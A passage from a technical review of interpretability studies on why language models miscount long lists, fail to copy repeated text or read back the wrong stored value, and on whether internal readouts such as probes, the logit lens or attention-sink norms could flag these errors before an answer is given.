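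Dai and Fan's results also show that long runs of identical tokens can't be the whole problem, since sequences with other tokens in them were harder to count. This counts against an older explanation of the limit in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024). The paper proves that a transformer's representations of neighbouring lengths become arbitrarily close as a run of repeated tokens grows, so at finite numerical precision the model eventually cannot distinguish them. It suggests inserting other tokens to keep the representations distinct.

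A model can use a rough sense of quantity even when it cannot name the number. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained models to count up to 49 objects in images and tested them on 50 to 99. The models could compare the larger quantities but could not produce the right number. They had never learned to connect quantities that large in images with number words, so their failure has a different cause from that of a model that loses count partway through a text. A similar test for text would be to ask a model which of two sequences past its counting limit is longer.

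### Edits at the final token

Dai and Fan next tested whether the models use the information that the probe can extract. They changed the state at the last prompt token along the direction that the probe reads, so that it indicated a different count. In about 1,500 trials of this and related edits, pushing along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. The edits were large enough to matter. In one model, a change of twenty counts moved the state more than half as far as the distance between two real count states. Only gpt-oss-120b reacted, in its later layers and to extreme values, but its answer jumped to one fixed number instead of following the edit.

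Replacing the entire state at that token with one from a sequence of a different length changed the answer only in late layers. At the last layer, it transferred the other sequence's answer in all 20 trials for every model. Replacing everything except the probe's direction worked equally well. Replacing only that direction never transferred an answer, so the models do not produce their numbers from the coordinate that the probe reads.

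The late state appears to carry output in general. Dai and Fan found the same behaviour when models repeated a number from the prompt or looked one up in a short list. Monitoring the last layers at this token will therefore mainly reveal which number the model will output, and much less about how the model arrived at it.

### Edits across the items

If the model doesn't read its count from that coordinate at the last token, it may read it from the items themselves. To test this, Dai and Fan shifted the part of the activations that represents the running count at every item from some point onwards. For example, they might give the tenth item the thirteenth's usual count component, the eleventh the fourteenth's, and so on. If the model relied entirely on these values, a shift of three would raise its answer by three.

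In three of the six models, the answer moved in the expected direction, but by less than the full shift. The table gives the average change in the answer per item of shift at the most responsive layer. It also gives the results of a second experiment, in which the researchers transplanted the states of the last few items.

| Model | Counting capacity | Change per item of shift, within the limit | Change per item of shift, past the limit | Exact predicted count after transplant |
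|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 36 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 10 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 7 of 18 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 9 of 20 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 0.07 | 0.10 | – |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 42 | 0.02 | −0.01 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 0.05 | 0.00 | – |

Shifts changed the answer only at the middle layers. Those at the first recorded layer did nothing, presumably because later layers recompute the count from the tokens, and those made after the answer had formed were too late to change it. Random changes of the same size mostly did not move the answer in the same direction, with a partial exception at one layer of gpt-oss-20b. The three models that did not respond may read the count at layers between the four that Dai and Fan recorded, or may use a different mechanism.

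Past the limit, shifting the internal count had almost no effect on the answer in any model. In Gemma 4 26B, however, a random change of the same size now changed the answer substantially. Checking whether a slight perturbation of the activations changes the answer might therefore serve as another alarm, but so far the evidence comes from one model.

Dai and Fan also tried to correct failed counts by compressing the internal values so that the last item carried the highest count the model could handle. This affected only Gemma, which then gave the compressed number. The edit let Gemma report its internal count again, but that count was wrong.

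### Transplanting the last few items

Another experiment shows where the running count passes from one item to the next. Suppose the model has processed 30 items, and the researchers replace its states for the last few with states from the end of a 20-item sequence, leaving the text unchanged. They then add five more items and ask for the total. A model that works from the text should answer 35, while one that continues from the transplanted states should answer 25.

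In gpt-oss-20b, replacing the states of the last eight items produced a count equal to the transplanted count plus the number of new items in 10 of 13 trials, and within one of that total in 12. Replacing the states of one, two or four items had no such effect. In Gemma, the effect required replacing the states of twelve items, and the count was exact in 9 of 20 trials, all with a transplanted count no higher than the model's own. Inserting a sequence's own states, or those of another sequence with the same count, changed nothing.

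The replacement had to begin early, by layer 8 or 9. The count that these models continue from is therefore spread over a stretch of recent items, and the models rebuild it from there. This fits the previous section's evidence that models update a count from its latest value. A monitor that watches a single token would capture only part of the count. The same kind of replacement also changes a model's record of where objects are.

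### Could the opposite trends serve as an alarm?

The gap between the early and late readouts is an obvious candidate for an anomaly signal. The two readouts give roughly the same number within the model's working range but diverge past its limit, and both are available before the model outputs its answer.

For example, if the limit is 50 items and the early readout rises by 0.4 for each item beyond it, the early readout would be 52 at 55 items. If the last-layer readout fell by 0.33 per extra item, the smallest drop among the six models, it would be about 48, leaving a gap of less than four items between the two readouts. With the largest drop, 1.69, the gap would be more than ten. Individual readouts can be off by about three items even when the model counts correctly, so the gap might be clear in one model and indistinguishable from noise in another.

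Dai and Fan did not test such an alarm. Their slopes summarise how readings change over many prompts, whereas a monitor gets one reading per layer from one prompt. They score individual readouts against the true count, but they report no AUROC or false-alarm rate for detecting a wrong answer. One of their measurements, the correct answer's margin over its competitors, did change sign exactly at each model's first error. But computing it requires knowing the correct answer, and under greedy decoding a negative margin is little more than another description of the error.

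A disagreement signal, which compares the early readout with the printed answer, would not solve the problem. At 60 items, the readout in the example above would give 54, so the signal would flag a correct answer of 60 but not a wrong answer of 54.

Length makes a fair test difficult, because a rule that predicts an error for any list of more than 50 items would do well without reading any activations. To beat that rule, a detector that reads activations has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones at the same length. Dai and Fan's data might allow this, because they recorded final-token states for eight symbols and two separators at every length up to 25% past the limit. Around the limit, some of those runs should be right and others wrong. The isolated errors below the limit would be another good test, since the length rule misses them all.

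For reasoning models, reply length is a signal that is easier to measure. In one model, the median reply grew from 1,400 tokens just before the limit to 21,000 just after it. Past the limit, length is a weaker sign of whether an individual answer is correct. The median there was about 2,100 reasoning tokens for correct answers and 2,700 for wrong ones.

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* tested an error detector on individual images. When the detector predicted an error, the model was asked to count again, which raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points. The images contained at most nine objects. On short lists, such as Venkatesh's ten apples, the activations can contain the right number even when the model prints a wrong one. Past a model's counting limit, none of the recorded layers holds the exact count, so asking again is less promising. It would be better to respond to a predicted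 error by passing the sequence to a counting program or having the model divide it into parts.

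## Correct counts that do not reach the answer

Small models miscount even ten-word lists, which are short by the standards of the last section. Venkatesh argues that in these cases the model has the right count internally, but a late step replaces it with a wrong number. If so, a monitor would have a correct count to compare with the answer.

Venkatesh tested two Llama 3.2 models and three Qwen2.5 models. Three of the five miscounted ten apples separated by spaces: Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The wrong number hardly depends on the length of the list. Llama-3.2-1B gives 8 for anything from 8 to 15 apples, and Llama-3.2-3B gives 14 from ten apples on. The answers drift upwards only beyond about 30 apples.

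Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars corrected Llama-3.2-3B's answer but not Llama-3.2-1B's. This fits Hasani and colleagues' evidence that models use separators to keep count. Venkatesh's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B conflict. One table shows a correct answer with commas, but no separator helped in a later experiment.

### The block that writes the wrong number

To find where the wrong number comes from, Venkatesh applied the logit lens on entry to each layer, after the attention heads and after the MLP block. The table shows which number scored highest at each point when the list contained ten apples.

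| Model | Layer | On entry | After attention | After MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

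In each model, an MLP block 85% to 93% of the way through the layers makes the final switch to the wrong number. Llama-3.2-3B comes closest to fitting the explanation that a correct count is overwritten. It reaches 14, returns to the correct 10, and then switches back to 14 at layer 26.

Venkatesh then disabled these blocks. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ablation replaced the layer 14 MLP block's output with zeros. In Llama-3.2-3B, one version of the ablation replaced the layer 26 block's output with its average over lists of different words.

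| Apples in the list | Llama-3.2-1B, intact | Llama-3.2-1B, block zeroed | Llama-3.2-3B, block averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

Removing the block from the smaller model never produced a correct answer, even for the one list the model had previously counted correctly. The block influences the output, but it was not suppressing a correct count. The larger model supports Venkatesh's account better. With the block's output averaged, its answers rise with the length of the list and are never more than one off. The averaged output presumably carries no information about the particular list, so that information must come from elsewhere in the model. Zeroing the same block worked less well and left the answer at 14 for lists of 10, 12 and 15 apples.

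### Was the correct count there to overwrite?

In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens shows 12 just before the switch to 8, although the list has ten apples. It shows 12 for every list length Venkatesh tested at that layer, from 7 to 15. In Llama-3.2-3B, it shows 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples, so the correct 10 in the first table is partly a coincidence. Venkatesh takes the constant input as evidence that the late block responds to the format of the list and does not count. But it also means that the number being replaced was not the count either, as far as the output layer can read it. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the lens can't show whether the replaced number was the count, because that model writes 10 as two tokens and the lens shows only single digits.

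The case for a correct count therefore rests on the probes. In Llama-3.2-1B they explain more than 99% of the variation in the count at every layer after the token embeddings. The thirteen training prompts have 3 to 15 apples, which gives the counts a variance of 14. An R² of 0.99 therefore leaves a typical error of

√(0.01 × 14) ≈ 0.37 items

which usually rounds to the right number. At the last layer of Llama-3.2-3B, where R² is 0.93, the typical error is about one item.

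These results do not necessarily contradict Dai and Fan, who found no exact count past a model's limit, because the two studies trained their probes differently. Ten apples is well past the limit that Dai and Fan measured for Llama-3.2-1B, but they trained only on lengths that the model could count and then extrapolated, while Venkatesh trained on lengths that the model gets wrong. Venkatesh's result shows that the activations for 9, 10 and 11 apples differ in a regular way. As the first section explained, that regularity could reflect the length of the prompt as easily as a count.

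The probes also fit better in cases where the model answers wrongly. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B count the ten apples correctly, but their probes explain only 86% and 84% of the variation at the last layer, less than in the models that fail. Within Llama-3.2-1B, the probes in layers 8 to 11 are off by 0.09 to 0.25 items for repeated words, where the model is wrong, and by 0.29 to 0.52 for different words, where it is right. A monitor that treated a clear internal count as a sign of a correct answer would rate these wrong answers as more reliable than the right ones.

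The late block might provide an anomaly signal. In Llama-3.2-3B, it raises the wrong answer's score relative to the correct one's by 1.75 when spaces separate the apples. With other separators, the model answers correctly and the block lowers that relative score by 2.1 to 4.1. However, when Venkatesh reworded the question as "how many", the block still raised it by 1.06 and the model answered 10. With another rewording, the lens still showed 8 after layer 26, and the model again answered 10. With one prompt per condition, we can't tell whether any threshold would separate failures from successes, and the measurement requires knowing the correct answer.

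### Suppression, crowding and misalignment

Other studies also find readable counts inside models that answer wrongly, but they explain differently why those counts don't reach the answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" most of the time, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly.

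Their probes separate counting from prompt length better than Venkatesh's, and no word appears in both the training and the test data. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy exceeds 90% in early layers for letters within a single token and exceeds 80% at the last token of the word. It falls below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Some of the count is therefore lost before any late block can suppress it.

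To measure suppression, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap

Δp = P(printed answer) − P(correct answer)

through the layers. The final layer widened this gap by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. They averaged it only over prompts that the model got wrong. In those cases the gap must end above zero, because the printed answer is the most probable one, and it starts near zero if neither number is likely in the early layers. The measurement can show where the wrong answer wins, but a rising gap alone does not show that a component is suppressing a correct one. A layer that always promotes "1" would also do so when the answer is 1, so its activity would not distinguish errors from correct answers.

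In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra attribute errors on large counts to crowding. In two models with about 30 billion parameters, the average activations for neighbouring large counts lie three to six times closer together than those for small counts. A probe can still recover the count, but the model's own readout becomes unstable. Suppressing some late MLP blocks improved accuracy on large counts by up to 20% without harming accuracy on small ones, which suggests that crowding and interference from late layers can occur together. A monitor could measure how close an activation lies to the averages for neighbouring counts, but crowding increases with the count, so this measure might mostly reflect the length of the list.

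The third explanation concerns the output layer. It gives each digit k a score by multiplying the final vector h with a row of weights w_k. Suppose the count c lies along a direction u, and r is everything else in the vector:

h = c·u + r

score(k) = w_k · h = c(w_k · u) + w_k · r

If u is perpendicular to every digit's row, w_k · u is zero and changing the count changes none of the scores. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* (Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues) reports this arrangement in models that fail to count up to nine. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) measures it in Qwen, Mistral and Pythia models. The absolute cosine between the count probe and the rows for number tokens, which would be 1 for parallel directions, averaged 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions, and never exceeded 0.032.

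Both studies tested the explanation by adjusting the output layer. Sunnam and colleagues restored single-digit counting accuracy by up to 80% by changing about 0.001% of the parameters. Garcia retrained the nine output-layer rows for digits in Qwen3-8B, which raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model could choose only among digits. Accuracy was zero when the model could write freely, because it began with other words. Retraining these rows amounts to training a linear probe on the final vector, so the improvement confirms that the count can be read from that vector but does not show that misalignment caused the original errors.

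Garcia's own results give several reasons for doubt:

- On counting questions in varied everyday language, Qwen3-8B was right 88.7% of the time, and the cosine was just as low, at 0.015.
- Fine-tuning the attention heads raised accuracy in free text from 7.2% to 83.1%, while the alignment of the count direction in layer 2 did not improve.
- Directions computed from differences between average activations gave a cosine of 0.038, about three times the random value, so the choice of probe matters.

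*Beyond the Readout* (2026) finds a number subspace by learning which directions change a model's answers when swapped. This subspace overlaps with the digit readout 47 to 62 times more than a random one would. Although most of the subspace lies outside the readout, the directions a model uses for numbers can be much better aligned with its output than a count probe suggests.

A monitor cannot use misalignment to identify failed runs, because the output weights, and therefore their angle to a fixed count direction, are the same in every run. Garcia does report one quantity that varies between runs, the number of layers in which the logit lens favours the right number. It averaged 15.5 of 36 layers on prompts the model answered correctly and 2.4 on those it got wrong. A monitor without the right answer could instead count the layers in which the lens favours the printed number, but Garcia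 did not test this. The original measure also depends on difficulty. Late in the model, the lens is right about 73% of the time for counts of 1 to 3 but never more than about 10% of the time for a count of 12.

### Sound components outvoted by faulty ones

A model can also answer wrongly when one component has the correct value but the others together favour a wrong one. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied models closing one to four parentheses at the end of a line of code. They applied the logit lens to each attention head's output separately and checked whether it favoured the correct closing token. Only a small minority of heads were right at least 70% of the time in any of the four cases, and most of those reached that level in only one case. However, one head in layer 30 of CodeLlama-7b was right almost every time, while the whole model was right 96%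 of the time on average.

Rai and colleagues then amplified the most reliable heads. GPT-2 XL had failed every test with three or four parentheses, but it reached about 100% accuracy after they amplified ten heads. The effect was smaller on arithmetic, where the largest gain was Pythia-6.9b's improvement in multiplication from 14% to 35%.

These results suggest a way to detect errors without training a new probe, by checking whether the token favoured by a reliable head differs from the token the model prints. In CodeLlama this might catch most of the errors with few false alarms, but Rai and colleagues did not test it. Within each of the four cases, their prompts differ only in a three-digit number, so the correct token is always the same and the head has to distinguish only four templates. They acknowledge that the synthetic data may exaggerate the effect of their method. In the other six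 models, no head was reliable in all four cases, so the check could not use the same head for every case.

### From a readable count to an alarm

A readable count can serve as a detector only if comparing it with the answer flags wrong answers without flagging right ones. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou and colleagues provide enough data to estimate how often the comparison would flag each kind of answer, although they did not build a detector. They gave seven models lists of 3 to 15 different words and trained a linear probe on the last layer to read the true count.

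An alarm could go off whenever the rounded probe reading differs from the printed number. It would catch at least the 85% to 96% of errors on which the probe is right, since the two numbers must then differ. It would flag a correct answer only when the probe is wrong, which happened for 0.4% to 6.2% of correct answers, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5 72B, the most accurate of the seven models, 1,000 lists would produce about 113 wrong answers. The alarm would catch at least 98 of them and would also flag about 27 correct answers.

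Those rates are good, and they do not come from flagging long lists. Qwen2.5 32B's errors follow a pattern that a check of token probability would also miss. The model counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5% of eleven-word lists, often answering 12. For eleven-word lists, after writing the first "1", it gave the wrong "2" a probability of 88.5%.

The alarm would still be unreliable. The probe may again measure only length. The version described earlier, trained on lists of up to ten words, also gave a count of about ten for every longer list, so an alarm based on it would flag nearly every correct answer for those lists.

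The same study casts doubt on a general remedy in the late layers. Multiplying the output of a late MLP block by −0.5 fixed 20% to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes similar mistakes. In a wider test on Qwen2.5 32B, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Telling the models to number the items before answering worked far better, bringing accuracy close to 100% in the three models tested. A detector that can't locate the cause of an error could still be used to trigger that instruction.

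### Detectors trained on counting errors in images

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, by El-Shangiti and colleagues, tests error detection directly. They gave four vision-language models, two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL, images with one to nine objects. The images came from four synthetic sets of 1,170 images each, which varied the objects' colours and shapes, and from CountBench, a set of real images. For each model and set, they trained a separate probe on each layer's activations at the last text token.

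Some probes predicted the true count, and others predicted the number the model would print. Two of the four detectors compare one prediction of each kind and flag an error when they differ, which is possible before the model answers. A third learns from the distance between the two predictions. The fourth is a small neural network that learns directly from examples labelled right or wrong, so it can use any difference between the two groups.

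On the InternVL2 models, the detectors reached F1 scores above 90%. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real errors, with recall, the share of errors caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score depends heavily on how often the model fails. InternVL2-1B miscounted 70% to 76% of the synthetic images. A detector that always reported an error would have perfect recall and a precision equal to the error rate, for an F1 of 82% to 87%. The trained detectors scored above 90%, so they beat this baseline by less than their scores alone suggest. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on about 8% of the images in one set, where always reporting an error would score only 14%, so the lower scores on the Qwen models do not necessarily mean worse detectors. The study does not report AUROC, which would have made the comparison easier. El-Shangiti and colleagues also chose each probe's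 layer by its score on held-out data, which may inflate the results somewhat.

A more serious problem is that errors become more common as the number of objects grows. In an appendix, El-Shangiti and colleagues warn that detectors trained on the image encoder, which processes the picture before it reaches the language model, probably just separate crowded images from sparse ones. The same objection applies to the detectors in the language model, since the true count can be read there too. In InternVL2-1B, errors were even easier to predict than the printed number, as one would expect if the detector relied partly on the number of objects. The disagreement detectors are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare two specific values. A fair test of all four would compare right and wrong answers on images with the same number of objects.

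When a detector predicted an error, El-Shangiti and colleagues asked the model the question again, adding its first answer and the words "That's definitely wrong." The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four detectors, for CountBench and for the synthetic set with mixed colours and shapes. For the "random images" column, they asked again about as many images as the detector had flagged, but chose them at random.

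| Model and images | First answer | Ask again always | Ask again on random images | Ask again when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B, synthetic | 26.5 | 23.5 | 24.0 | 31.8 |
| InternVL2-4B, synthetic | 34.6 | 50.9 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, synthetic | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, synthetic | 79.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 83.8 |
| InternVL2-1B, CountBench | 40.2 | 49.2 | 46.8 | 47.0 |
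| InternVL2-4B, CountBench | 51.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, CountBench | 72.9 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CountBench | 79.9 | 89.0 | 81.1 | 88.6 |

Using the detector to choose which images to ask about again improved accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and image set, by 5.3 percentage points on average. But the largest gain, 15.6 points for InternVL2-4B, was slightly smaller than the gain from asking again about every image. The detector did better than always asking again in 12 combinations, worse in 7 and the same in one. Its main practical advantage is that it requires fewer repeat questions and puts fewer correct answers at risk. In a test on InternVL2-1B, choosing images with the detector raised accuracy on all four synthetic sets, while choosing them by output entropy lowered it on two.

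When told to reconsider, InternVL2-1B, the smallest model, corrected only 8% to 17% of the errors that the detectors had correctly flagged on the synthetic sets. Picking one of the other eight numbers at random would correct 12.5% of them. So although the count is readable, there is little sign that this model can retrieve it on a second attempt. Qwen3-VL-8B did better, correcting 25% to 61%.

In another experiment, the researchers pushed InternVL2-1B's activations in the direction for the correct count. Accuracy on one set rose from about 27% to 46%, while random pushes did not help, so the direction can influence the answer. But the researchers used the true count to choose the direction, which a monitor would not have.

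The study does not test whether a detector trained on one set of images works on another. El-Shangiti and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, including the training, on CountBench. The results show that the method can also work on real images, but an operator would need labelled errors from their own images.

Only this study in the section trains detectors of counting failure and scores them on separate examples. The data from Ait Hou and colleagues imply that a second detector would work well within its training range. Venkatesh, Datta and colleagues, Bai and Mehrotra, and the two studies of misalignment show that a count can be read from the model's internals in many cases where its answer is wrong, and some of their interventions identify components that contribute to the error. None of these studies measures how often a sign of failure also appears when the model is right.

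## Copying text and reading back a stored value

When a model copies a passage or reads back a stored value, the correct output is already in the prompt, unlike in counting, and the model only has to find and reproduce it. Models do this often. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in one large collection of web text repeat a token from earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch.

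### How induction heads copy

Attention heads called induction heads do much of this copying. Suppose a text contains the word "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and the model has just reached another "w". An induction head attends to the earlier "ax", the token that followed "w" the first time, and raises its score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the vector at "ax" also records that "w" came before it. The induction head matches the current "w" against this information and attends to "ax". After the model outputs "ax", the same steps retrieve "wing".

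Models can also copy whole words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified "concept" induction heads, which attend to the last token of a word and carry over its meaning. Translation depends on these heads, while copying nonsense depends on heads that copy token by token. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the 32 strongest token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B with averages, the model began to paraphrase. It turned "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" into "I have reread my comments on his lines".

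When a model paraphrases text it should have quoted, the error is easy to miss because the paraphrase is fluent and means nearly the same thing. If intact models also make this error, weak activity in the token-copying heads might reveal it, but Feucht and colleagues did not test this.

The closest test concerns answers that a document does not support. An induction head that finds no match tends to attend to the first token of the text. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, noticed this pattern in many unsupported answers. Their detector measures how loosely attention ties an answer's tokens to the prompt, which is related to attention on the first token but does not measure it directly. One version used only the four strongest copying heads, so it needed no labelled errors. The table compares the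 detector's AUROC with that of the highest token entropy in the answer.

| Model and questions | Four copying heads | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, conversational | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Llama-2-7B, long answers | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B, conversational | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B, long answers | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The copying heads were much better than entropy in one case and about as good in the others. An unsupported answer is also a different kind of error from a mistake in exact copying, where the heads may find a match in the wrong place.

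Godey and Artzi's design would make copying easier to observe. They add a component that points to an earlier token and copies it, and a gate that sets how much the model relies on this component. The model uses a further output when no earlier token is suitable. A monitor could read these values at every step, but Godey and Artzi built the component to improve training and did not use it to detect errors.

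### Copying long repetitions

Matching works only if the preceding tokens single out one place in the source, and in a long run of "a"s every place fits equally well. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that leading models copy random letters almost flawlessly but often write too much or stop too soon when the source repeats one letter. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) cites an extreme example in which Qwen3.5 had to copy 300 identical characters and wrote 79,984 in one case and 224 in another. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) uses strings of only two symbols. Every model became less accurate as the strings got longer, and accuracy was especially poor when the strings contained many repeated parts.

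Dai and Fan found a similar limit when models copy the comma-separated letters from their counting tests. They told two models to pass a sequence unchanged to a software tool, then counted the items the tool received. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied exactly up to 420 items, above its counting capacity of 352. On longer sequences it omitted blocks of round-number length, so the copies were 50 to 200 items short. Claude Sonnet 5 copied exactly up to 448 items, about five times its counting capacity of 89, and then began to duplicate content. In both cases the tool received a well-formed list with the wrong number of items and no warning.

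Dai and Fan observed only behaviour here, so they cannot tell whether the models misread the sequence, lose their place or fail to stop.

Guo and colleagues' theory gives a reason why an internal sign of progress might be missing altogether. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, called value vectors, from the positions it attends to. If every position in a run has the same value vector v, the average is

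α₁v + α₂v + … + αₙv = v, because the weights α add up to 1

The head's output is then the same however it distributes its attention within the run. The run's length can still affect the share of attention that goes to other tokens, but that share shrinks as the run grows, and computers round small changes away. In bfloat16, a common number format for language models, adding 1 repeatedly gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds to 256. Real systems often use a more precise format for such sums, which delays the problem.

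Some transformers get information about position only from an adjustment to attention that stops changing beyond some distance. For these models, Guo and colleagues prove that once a run of identical tokens is long enough, adding another leaves the final vector and the next-token scores exactly the same. *Transformers need glasses!* had shown only that the values before and after the addition become arbitrarily close as the run grows. If such a model correctly writes the last "a" of a long copy, it must then write another, because its state is the same as one step earlier. No probe on that state could detect that the copy is complete.

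The proof does not cover most current models, which encode position by rotating the vectors used to compute attention. But Guo and colleagues trained small models of that type, and these also failed on long runs, even at lengths within their training range. The limit is not inherent to transformers, since a modified design that also rotates the value vectors copied almost perfectly up to about 5,000 tokens.

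### Repeated tokens mistaken for the start of a text

Repetition can have a large effect on the activations, even though the number of repetitions may leave no usable trace. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied why models that should keep repeating one word eventually drift into unrelated text. They link the failure to the attention sink, a usually harmless pattern in which many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token.

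In Llama-2-7B, the sink develops in three steps:

1. Heads in the first layer tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it receives only its own value vector, which sets it apart from later tokens.
2. In an early MLP block, one or two neurons respond to this difference by adding very large values to the first token's vector. Its norm, or length, becomes far greater than that of an ordinary token.
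3. Heads in later layers attend strongly to the vector with the large norm.

A long run of one token sets off the same process, because the average of identical value vectors is the same as a single one. Text before the run delays this. If ten other tokens precede the run and a head weights all positions equally, those ten get half the attention after ten repetitions but only 2% after 500. Yona and colleagues prove that the last repeated token's representation approaches that of the same token alone. In Llama-2, the norm of that representation also rises with each repetition towards that of the first token. A sink appeared after about 450 repetitions in the first LLaMA 7B, 1,000 in Llama-2-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B.

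The researchers set the neurons' outputs to zero while the model processed 1,200 repetitions. The large norms dropped sharply, both at the first token and across the repetitions. This shows that the neurons produce the norms, but not that the norms cause the drift into other text.

To address that, Yona and colleagues ran a second intervention in which they left the neuron unchanged at the first token and held it at an ordinary value at every other token. In the examples they show, the model then kept repeating the word as instructed. They give no success rate, so the evidence for this last link is thinner. The change otherwise did little harm, and no score moved by as much as two percentage points across five benchmarks and three models.

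Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) narrow down the cause in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They forced the 16th token of ordinary sentences to attend only to itself. The share of heads that treated this token as a sink rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B-v0.3. They also tested sequences of 64 identical tokens without a start marker. In Llama-3.2-3B, very large activations appeared at every position even though attention was spread out. Inserting one different token near the beginning stopped these activations from that point on. The trigger therefore seems to be an attention output containing a single, unmixed value vector. The pattern was consistent in three of the five models, but weaker and dependent on the chosen tokens in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia-1B.

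### Could the norm serve as an alarm?

The norm is an attractive anomaly signal because it takes little computation and requires neither a probe nor the right answer. A monitor could compare each new token's norm in an early layer with that of the first token. The norm also rises gradually, so it might give a warning before the text goes wrong. Neither Yona and colleagues nor Kiya and colleagues tested it as a detector.

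Such a detector would miss some cases. In Llama-2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" never produced a sink. Dai and Fan's sequences may not produce one either, because they alternate letters with commas, so the heads always average over at least two different value vectors. If they don't, the norm would stay ordinary even when the model drops a hundred items.

A monitor that flags large norms would also raise false alarms. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found tokens with at least ten times the usual norm in ordinary mathematical reasoning. In DeepSeek-14B, these tokens looked normal until layer 22, so a monitor that reads only the first few layers might avoid these false alarms. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that repeated input made the norms nearly uniform across positions in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, so a monitor that looks for one position with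 a norm unlike the rest would find nothing.

A few lines of code can count identical tokens in a row, so the norm, like the counting readouts, is worth using only if it separates failures from successes on runs of the same length. When a task requires an exact copy, ordinary software can compare the copy with the source. Internal signs are more useful when the difficulty is choosing which part of the prompt to reproduce.

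### Reading back the wrong value

A model often needs to retrieve one of several values in its prompt. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways of doing this: by the position of the value's group in the list, by the name paired with the value, and by a pointer from the value back to itself. The paper examines how retrieval by position breaks down as the list grows.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, call such errors "procedural hallucinations", meaning wrong answers when the prompt determines the right one. In one of their tasks, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and later KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and the model must then give the value of KEY1. In another, the prompt gives a single key three values in turn, and the model must give the first. The answer is always one token from a set C of about 50 candidates.

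Two margins separate the ways to fail. With z(x) for the model's score for token x and V for the correct value,

gate margin = (highest z in C) − (highest z outside C)

value margin = z(V) − (highest z among the other candidates)

If the gate margin is negative, the model outputs a non-candidate token, such as punctuation. If the gate margin is positive and the value margin is negative, it outputs a wrong candidate. For instance, suppose the correct answer is "apple" and the scores are 7 for "banana", 5 for "apple" and 4 for the best non-candidate token. The gate margin is then 3 and the value margin is −2, so the model answers "banana".

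In Qwen2.5-3B, 65% of the errors were wrong candidates with 256 filler tokens after each key, and 98% were with 512. This was partly because the filler repeated the competing value twelve times. When the filler was a single repeated token, most errors were failures to give any candidate (79% at 256 tokens and 99% at 512). The same loss of accuracy can therefore go unnoticed or be obvious, depending on the surrounding text.

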